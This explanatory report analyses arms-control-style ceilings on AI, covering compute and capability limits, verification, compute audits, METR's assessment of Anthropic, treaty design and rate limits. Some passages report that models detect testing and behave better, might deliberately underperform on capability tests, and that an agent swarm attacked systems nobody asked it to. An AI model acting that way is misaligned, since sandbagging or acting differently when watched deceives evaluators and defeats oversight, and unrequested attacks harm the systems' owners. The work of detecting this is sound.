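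A treaty's definition of the unit would have to specify the success rate and which humans to time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons were about five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. The tasks used to measure horizons were also tidier than most real work, and models did worse on messier ones.

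Small changes to the analysis have large effects on a model's measured time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculation with allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A model measured at 24 hours might then have a true horizon between about 10 and 55 hours. A ceiling depends on the level of the horizon, which is much less trustworthy than the trend.

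Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

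AI capability is getting harder to measure, mainly because few of the test tasks are still too hard for models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes even the expanded set as "nearly saturated". Longer tasks cost more to create, and METR has to pay skilled people to work on each one for days to find out how long it takes.

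Saturation is a particular problem for a ceiling. If a model passes nearly every test, the results show only a minimum level of capability, but a regulator needs to know that the model's capability does not exceed the limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved yet. Solving one would be informative, but a model might fail only because the problem was exceptionally hard.

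METR also reports that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and can behave better as a result. They might also deliberately do badly on capability tests, and METR has been improving the software it uses to catch this. Human behaviour can distort measurements too. In a METR experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers, some declined to take part or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured.

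### Limits before, during and after training

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run starts and cancel the run if it would exceed a compute limit. Loss is harder to predict, but developers can forecast it from smaller models, measure it repeatedly during pretraining, and stop if it approaches the limit. A cap on loss could therefore work before the model is finished, provided that the test is practical to repeat and the developer wants to comply.

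Limits on index scores or time horizons take effect later in a model's development. Testers can try an unfinished model, but its final score depends on post-training, as the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 shows. The negotiators of the nuclear test limit tolerated one or two slight breaches a year because the yield of an explosion was also hard to predict exactly. Unlike an explosion, though, a model that exceeds the limit remains on the company's computers, where staff can use it and a thief can copy it.

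Companies already set capability thresholds and later test for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and decide how test results will affect a model's development or release. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with or without the model's help. The difference in success between the two groups measures a danger far more directly than a general index does. These thresholds usually trigger safeguards, though, and cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test.

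A government could allow for error by setting a capability limit well below the level it fears. By ErnestScribbler's estimate, it would have to stop developers at a measured horizon of 43 hours to keep true horizons under 100 hours. Developers would give up about four months of progress at the 2026 pace to guard against a danger that the tests had not yet found. Even a model that passed would need new tests after every round of post-training, which could raise its capability without changing its pretraining loss or the compute used for pretraining.

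## Checking compliance with an AI ceiling

Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record a 150-kiloton explosion, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors therefore have to get closer to the work, and closer inspection reveals more information that a rival could use.

### What governments can see from outside

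Governments have checked some arms limits without entering the other side's territory. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that governments relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with the SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes that they check limits on AI the same way, with methods including satellites, thermal images and intercepted signals.

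These means work best on large, distinctive objects. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An AI data centre resembles both. It is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips, a large power supply and cooling, but the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.

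How hard it is to hide a forbidden run depends on where the ceiling is. The draft treaty measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", each able to perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. The table shows how long groups of these chips, running at full speed, would take to reach two possible ceilings. Real runs often take two or three times as long.

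| H100 chips | Power, without cooling | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years |
| 400 | 280 kilowatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

A developer who wanted to pass 10^26 FLOP in secret within four months would have to hide about 10,000 chips, but 400 would be enough to pass 10^24, the draft treaty's ceiling. Those 400 chips would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket and cost about $12.5 million at the 2025 prices in the draft. A satellite is unlikely to find them, though an informer or a purchase record might reveal them. A stricter ceiling is therefore harder to check from outside. Limits on nuclear tests had the same problem, because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

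### Declared and inspected clusters

The draft treaty would close this gap by requiring governments to declare where their chips are. The rule would apply to any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place or exchange data fast enough to work together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify.

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them to declared sites. A new International Superintelligence Agency would inspect the sites, check the inventories and follow chips in transit. A simple majority of its 15-member executive council could approve a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the council, but only one vote each.

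Clusters below the threshold could stay undeclared. According to the table, a cluster at the threshold would have to run continuously for two years to reach the ceiling. Several clusters together could reach it sooner, so the draft forbids owners from linking them or moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

A chip inventory sets an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done, because the total number of operations can't exceed the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time. This is enough to clear a small site. But a data centre with 100,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon while lawfully serving customers, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips did, even if they knew where every chip was.

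### Logs of what the chips did

Dean and Larsen's plan to cap the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities work depends on an audit of this kind. Each company would log every job its chips ran, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also attach the code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. An outside auditor would then verify the figures.

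The company would also have to describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in this class went to capabilities work, the chance that none of the 30 choices would be a capabilities project would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the share were only 2%, the chance would be about 55%. The sample would therefore usually expose a large deception but often miss a small one, provided that readers could recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

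Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even with that incentive. The 6% figure is a forecast for a system they were still proposing, and they say in their blog post on the plan that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

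Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that an auditor has to confirm both that the visible computation went where the company claims and that no computation is hidden. An error as small as 6% would therefore require a complete inventory, honest logs, correct labels, and a fair way to convert hours on different chips into a common unit.

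The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities work could be using 26%. That is 1.3 times the reported share, the same uncertainty factor that American officials claimed for their on-site measurements of nuclear yield. Under a 15% cap, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times the limit. If the error is instead 6% of the reported share, a company that reports 20% could be using at most about 21%.

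Dean and Larsen worry most about companies doing work on outside computers and labeling capabilities work as something harmless, because both can happen without explicit deception. They want companies to state in their disclosures that they do neither. These disclosures would at first be part of the safety framework required by California's SB 53, and later part of documents with stronger legal penalties. A developer might also split up its work to stay under a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to detect this.

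AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research, with limited exceptions, instead of judging the purpose of each project. A company that did capabilities work under that label would be giving that work to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

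These schemes rely on an auditor whom the company lets in and a court that can punish a false report. Rival governments have neither, so they would need records that are harder to forge. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps on network cables would record the data passing between machines. A secure computing environment would repeat some of the calculations, check that the results matched, and release only a statement in an agreed format. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace the repeated calculations.

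The design's author expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would not be enough. If so, a compute ceiling loses some of the appeal of being a simple number, because inspectors would need to examine much more than that number to catch a government determined to evade it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even perfect logs don't measure how capable a model is or how fast a company is progressing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside the companies. In 2026 METR, which produces the time-horizon estimates, looked for such evidence inside Anthropic.

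METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

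METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, so an inspector who checked only training compute would have missed it.

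Access also revealed that Anthropic's private risk report differed from its public one. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2, described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, and added that the factor might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

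The private figures did not contradict the public statement, but they showed how close the company was to the threshold. METR had found the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report less convincing. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey whose sample size and framing it criticised.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence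 that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, which are much better evidence than a company's unsupported word. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

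Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that this kind of access raises questions about independence. METR worked in Anthropic's offices and under its redaction rules. Under a ceiling, the company would also have more to lose from a bad result, and evaluators would need a right of entry that didn't depend on its goodwill.

### What monitoring gives away

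Anthropic's redactions are a commercial example of a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control. Lamberth and Scharre quote their argument that a state needs transparency to be sure its rival is complying, but the same transparency may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in an arms race or a war. Agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough for the inspecting side and is safe enough for the inspected one. Daley explains that such a level is hardest to find when inspectors must enter sites that house both permitted and prohibited work.

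Model weights are the most dangerous thing to expose, because anyone who copies them has the model. A foreign officer touring a battleship could not copy the ship. Under the draft treaty, the international agency could demand copies of a model during and after training. The agency would then hold models from many countries, and one theft from it could do more damage than a theft from any single company. Letting inspectors test a model on its developer's own machines would be safer, but they would need proof that they were testing the right model.

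Training data is less exposed to a brief inspection because there is so much of it. Under the draft, the agency's staff would have supervised access to all of it, with logs and safeguards against copying. But an inspector could still learn how a developer selects and generates data, and Patel and Han's results suggest that this knowledge is valuable.

Training methods are the hardest to protect, because an inspector can remember a good idea without copying a file. A compute ceiling would also make these methods more valuable, since developers who can't use more computation can get ahead only by using it better. Competitors would therefore most want the code that inspectors need to see.

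An inspector who collects even bare totals for long enough can learn something from them. Daley points out that a series of compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A government also has to consider what better AI systems might later extract from stored records.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, in which the monitoring system separates proof of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side verify what the inspectors kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of that other information in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that the approach would work against a hostile state.

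Governments also have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists did not set either figure. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which one government restricts access for fear of spying and domestic critics in the rival country cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

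### Calibration, error and tolerance

Seismologists could not settle their argument over Soviet yields until they had recorded explosions whose size they knew from another source. The equivalent for compute would be a set of training runs on various chips, with the number of operations known in advance. Auditors would estimate each run's total from power use, network traffic and logs, then compare their estimates with the known totals to measure their error.

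Rival governments have not agreed on a set of methods for checking compliance with an AI ceiling. Daley wants government agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to begin joint trials, unofficially if necessary. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI trials would need much shorter cycles.

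Capability measures could be calibrated on models with published weights, because anyone can run them. Two laboratories could score the same ten open models and see how their scales differed. METR's results show why this would help. The acceleration of 1.9 times on Anthropic's index fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. As in the dispute over Soviet rock, the size of the estimate depends on a correction that can't be determined from the measurements alone.

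Several measures of capability already exist, including pretraining loss, test indices and time horizons. They are less independent than different kinds of seismic wave, because a model that deliberately did badly in tests could lower both its index score and its time horizon. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, partly by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

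METR also states its margin of error, which is better than giving a single score. The top of its confidence interval is about 1.5 times the central estimate, similar to the accuracy of three seismic methods combined without calibration. But the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so nobody could have used these figures to determine whether Anthropic was breaking a rule against progress at more than twice the earlier rate.

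The Threshold Test Ban Treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The draft AI treaty is much stricter, and presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A government that discovers a run has exceeded the limits by mistake must report and halt it, but the run can resume if the agency approves. The draft sets no margin for breaches small enough to overlook. A capability ceiling would need one more than a compute ceiling would, because a model's final score is harder to predict than its training compute.

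Instruments will also raise false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post presenting the same low-trust design, recommends testing the system to find its typical false positives. It also proposes that the two sides agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The United States and the Soviet Union had a right to consult each other about suspicious nuclear tests but had no such procedure, and the charge of "likely" violations stood for years.

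An AI procedure would have to be much faster. Daley wants monitoring to continue during training, because a warning about a forbidden run is no use to a government once someone has copied the model. Inspectors would have a few hours to detect a run of 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips.

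## Arguments over whether arms limits are a good model for AI

Even if inspectors could check a ceiling on AI, governments might be wrong to want one. Critics argue that AI differs too much from battleships and bombs, and some expect any limit to help their rivals. The draft treaties are based on the view that the danger justifies a ceiling anyway. Scharre and Lamberth, who compared earlier attempts at arms control for CNAS, take a middle position. They think governments probably can't ban all military uses of AI but might restrict some, depending on how useful a weapon is, how horrible people find it and whether an agreement is practical. By that standard, a general ceiling would be hard to achieve, because nearly every government and large company wants what it would restrict.

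### A civilian technology made by companies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.) The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change an inspector could see. In their view, states really compete over inputs such as chips, factories, skilled people and electricity.

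Earlier limits covered more than weapons that states made for themselves. The missile regime covers fuels and gyroscopes that companies sell for civilian uses, and the 1976 companion to the nuclear test treaty limited nuclear explosions for digging canals. Governments applied these agreements through national law. Daley expects the same for AI, with national laws binding laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters.

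A compute ceiling also removes the need to judge what a model is for, because it limits one of the inputs on Dodge and Hochberg's own list. They deny that computing time is "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want strict controls on exports of AI chips and on remote access to them. The two positions are compatible only because export controls depend on cooperation from allies, whereas a ceiling requires the rival to cooperate. They therefore object mainly to trusting China, and less to limiting a civilian technology.

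A harder objection to answer is that a ceiling on AI could delay new medicines, whereas Britain's cancellation of its battlecruisers deprived nobody of treatment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would reduce such delays by letting two-thirds of its executive council exempt projects such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But every exemption gives developers a reason to relabel their work as exempt.

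Because companies make the technology, a ceiling can also protect whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The 5:5:3 naval ratio likewise preserved the fleets' existing ranking. Amodei answers that governments should impose the rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

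### Changing the limit and leaving the treaty

The Washington treaty required only one review of new technology, after eight years, and any amendment needed every party's agreement. That timetable would be far too slow for AI. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues found, they will grow about a thousandfold in three years.

*A Tentative Draft* would allow much faster changes. The head of its international agency could change the compute thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. If council members did not reach a consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. The council would have 15 members and a quorum of ten, so as few as six votes could change the limit for every party.

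No naval power in 1922 would have let a majority of other governments set the size of its fleet. The version by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes, which makes it easier for those two countries to join but risks deadlock. Majority rule is also risky, because a simple majority could raise the ceiling for everyone. The draft requires a two-thirds vote to exempt a single medical project, so loosening the limit for everyone would be easier than making one exception.

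Changes to the treaty's basic purposes or voting rules would be slower. A third of the parties would have to support considering an amendment, and a single objection would defeat it. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years.

*A Tentative Draft* would set much stricter rules for leaving than the 1922 Washington treaty did. When Japan gave notice, it ended the Washington treaty for everyone and kept its ships. Under the draft, a government could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, the same test as in the nuclear test treaty, but the others would stay bound. During those 12 months, the departing government would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them under the agency's control.

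The authors note that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without a rule requiring departing governments to surrender their chips, a government could build up its supply under an AI treaty and use it freely after leaving. But a government that leaves because it wants more powerful AI has little reason to surrender its chips. The rule would work only if the remaining parties were willing to enforce it, and a great power that objected to it might never join.

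### Whether one breach could be decisive

Other countries could tolerate a small secret excess under the naval treaties, but *A Tentative Draft* argues that the world could not tolerate a successful breach of an AI ceiling. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its notes compare the danger of a single superintelligence, built by a country outside the treaty, to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

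The size of the breach matters, however. Suppose a developer exceeded a compute ceiling by 24%, the most that *Bismarck* may have exceeded its limit. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, this would raise the model's score by 0.168 × ln 1.24, or about 0.036 points. The best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, so the excess would equal about 24 days of progress. A breach could be decisive only if it were far larger, or if a dangerous ability appeared just above the ceiling. Nobody can rule that out, which is a reason to set the ceiling well below the level feared to be dangerous and respond calmly to small breaches.

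Others argue that even a large breach would not be decisive. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one", so a rival's forbidden model could be countered by outbuilding it, as with a battleship. Whether this would work depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If this happened very fast, the first developer to achieve it might leave everyone else behind. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers the strongest version of recursive self-improvement unsettled, but thinks weaker forms could still move faster than institutions can respond.

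The belief that one breach could be decisive also affects who would sign. Daley points out that some arms agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could hurt it. If a lead in AI could bring a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no comparable reason for restraint and might refuse even to be monitored. This assumes that the leader expects to control what it builds. The draft reflects an expectation that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, and a leader who agreed would not expect to gain from winning. Governments that agree AI is extremely powerful might therefore still disagree about a ceiling, because they disagree about whether anyone could control AI.

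### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why China would favour arms control for AI. They say China intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party ensured that Chinese ones did not. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it gains when everyone else slows down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record in the Cold War, and conclude that the United States must go "as quickly as possible".

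Earlier caps give Dodge and Hochberg some support. Germany lied about the size of the battleship *Bismarck*, and Britain believed it, but the Soviet Union appears to have kept to the nuclear test limit. A difference in legal systems matters most when each government polices itself, as the naval powers did. It matters less if foreign inspectors can enter sites in both countries, though Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary.

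Their own alternative depends on enforcement too, because smuggled chips would weaken export controls as well as a ceiling. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access, and they think a Western advantage in these could last up to ten years. But they also report that Singapore charged three men over a scheme to disguise where servers with restricted chips were going, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services.

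American restraint might slow China as well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that if American companies had weaker models and methods, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. Dodge and Hochberg's belief that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models supports this argument. According to Stanton, Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls, blocks on remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights.

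In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that domestic rules are enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

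Such a deal would need more than the two parties that signed the test treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's idea of a coordinated pause "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race can't slow down. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. That example is discouraging because the United States left the main agreement, a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union, in 2019 and accused Russia of breaking it.

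### How an escalator clause would work

China might also stay outside the treaty, as Japan stayed outside the naval treaty of 1936. The 1936 treaty had an escalator clause, which let signatories exceed the limits if an outsider did. *A Tentative Draft* has no such clause, so its parties could not train larger models even if China did. Drafters could adapt the 1936 clause.

Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and a country outside the treaty trains a model with four times as much compute. The table shows one possible timetable.

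| Day | AI agreement | Naval treaty of 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A party presents evidence of the outsider's run | A party announces that an outsider has built or ordered a ship above the limits |
| 10 | The treaty's agency decides whether the evidence is good enough | Each government judged for itself |
| 10 to 40 | The parties consult and press the outsider to stop | The parties consulted for up to three months |
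| 40 | Each party may train models with up to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, under the usual inspections | Each party could exceed the limit as it had announced |
| 405 | The higher limit lapses unless the parties renew it | The higher limit had no such expiry |

The agency's ruling on day 10 addresses the problem that arose in 1938, when three governments raised the battleship limit without convincing evidence that Japan had exceeded it. But proof could be hard to get, because a cluster of 400 chips running at full speed could finish the outsider's run in about four months, and a satellite would probably miss a cluster that small.

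On Ho and colleagues' scale, a fourfold increase in compute is worth about five months of recent progress, so raising the ceiling by that much once would be a modest concession. But if the outsider quadrupled its compute each time the parties caught up, three rounds would raise the ceiling to 6.4 × 10^25, 64 times the original. As with the naval clause, the least restrained country would set the limit for everyone.

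An escalator clause makes the most sense if the main danger is a rival's power. A second large battleship offset the first, and a second powerful model might do the same by helping to defend against it. But if the danger is that people lose control of the model, a second one adds another chance of disaster. The draft treats loss of control as the greater danger, so it would have members try to stop the outsider instead of matching it. By default, members would not sell the outsider chips, and they would try sanctions first. As a last resort, the treaty would authorise sabotage, seizure of chips or military attacks.

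Members would agree not to treat these "protective actions" as aggression, but the country under attack would not have promised this. Using the clause against a nuclear power might start a war. An escalator clause is far less dangerous to use, and governments may be more willing to join a treaty that lets them respond without fighting.

Companies could make similar conditional promises. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one laboratory stops training and resumes if the others don't follow. Irving warns, though, that such a condition can require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do, which companies don't usually do. A clear number of days and a neutral agency would help, but somebody would still have to decide whether the outsider had exceeded the limit.

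### Danger below the line

An AI ceiling could miss dangerous models, as the missile thresholds missed small missiles with biological warheads. Some of the danger comes from models that already exist. Dodge and Hochberg describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in roughly four cases. A ban on larger training runs would leave such a model in use.

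The number of copies matters too, and a ceiling on each model doesn't limit how many run together, just as the nuclear test limit didn't restrict the number of warheads. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

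Stolen algorithms are also dangerous below the ceiling. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes a rule that stops a company only when auditors find its model unsafe. He compares this to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, where the brakes may not work as fast as expected. A ceiling set close to the feared level carries the same risk of stopping too late.

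*A Tentative Draft* deals with part of this by combining numerical limits with judgement, as the missile regime did in 1993. Its agency could pause a permitted training run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also test models made within the limits and lower the limits based on the results. These powers would not cover unreported runs below 10^22 FLOP and would do little about criminals who use existing models. A treaty against superintelligence doesn't have to solve every problem with AI, but governments would need other rules for the rest.

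### Limiting the rate of progress

A government that doesn't know where the danger begins could limit how fast AI improves instead of how capable it becomes. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 27 hours, meaning they can do tasks that take people that long. A fixed ceiling of 100 hours would stop developers in less than seven months at the 2026 pace. If the rule instead let the time horizon double no more than once a year, developers would take nearly two years to reach 100 hours. Reaching 1,000 hours would take a little over five years, compared with about 19 months at the 2026 pace.

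A rate limit doesn't require anyone to forecast which level is dangerous, or diplomats to keep renegotiating a ceiling. It also suits METR's time horizons, because their trend is more reliable than their level, though estimates of changes over a few months are much less certain. If some level of capability is dangerous, a rate limit only postpones it, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

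Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, coordinating among democracies on safety standards and the rate of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) turned these into five principles for American legislation. The first three would require companies to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, submit it to mandatory testing, and admit evaluators with employee-like access. The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is "pacing the frontier".

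Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. The 1936 naval treaty also made navies wait four months before starting a new ship. A waiting period is easier to measure than a model's capabilities, but an auditor would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and check how the company uses them.

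Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much time such waits would gain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
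| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delay can exceed the waiting period because each new model brings another wait, but it is still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Even the longer delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

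Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the loss of human control, a 14-day wait for each generation adds 84 days in total. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do.

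Amodei rejects stopping as "infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. A delay can hurt one company and still barely slow the technology, which is a good argument for applying the rule to everyone.

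The fifth principle, despite its name, is partly a limit on levels. Governments would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Leicht calls these rules "safety gates" and distinguishes them from speed limits and limits on inputs such as compute. He thinks lasting control of the pace would need all three. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because a gate requires a disputed judgement about whether a model is safe.

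Opposition to any of these rules remains strong. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) recalls that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dissented from the September plan and that Washington called it a hoax. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but one scholar told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto it.

### Warning without a cap

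Daley proposes a weaker agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and let a joint body monitor it. The agreement would prohibit only undeclared or unmonitored runs above that amount, so the threshold would trigger these requirements without capping compute or restricting capability.

Each government would gain time to react to the other's progress and have less reason to assume the worst. The agreement would also avoid several objections to a ceiling. Nobody would have to give up a useful model, and better algorithms would not force the parties to bargain over a lower limit, although the parties would eventually have to update the number that triggers a declaration.

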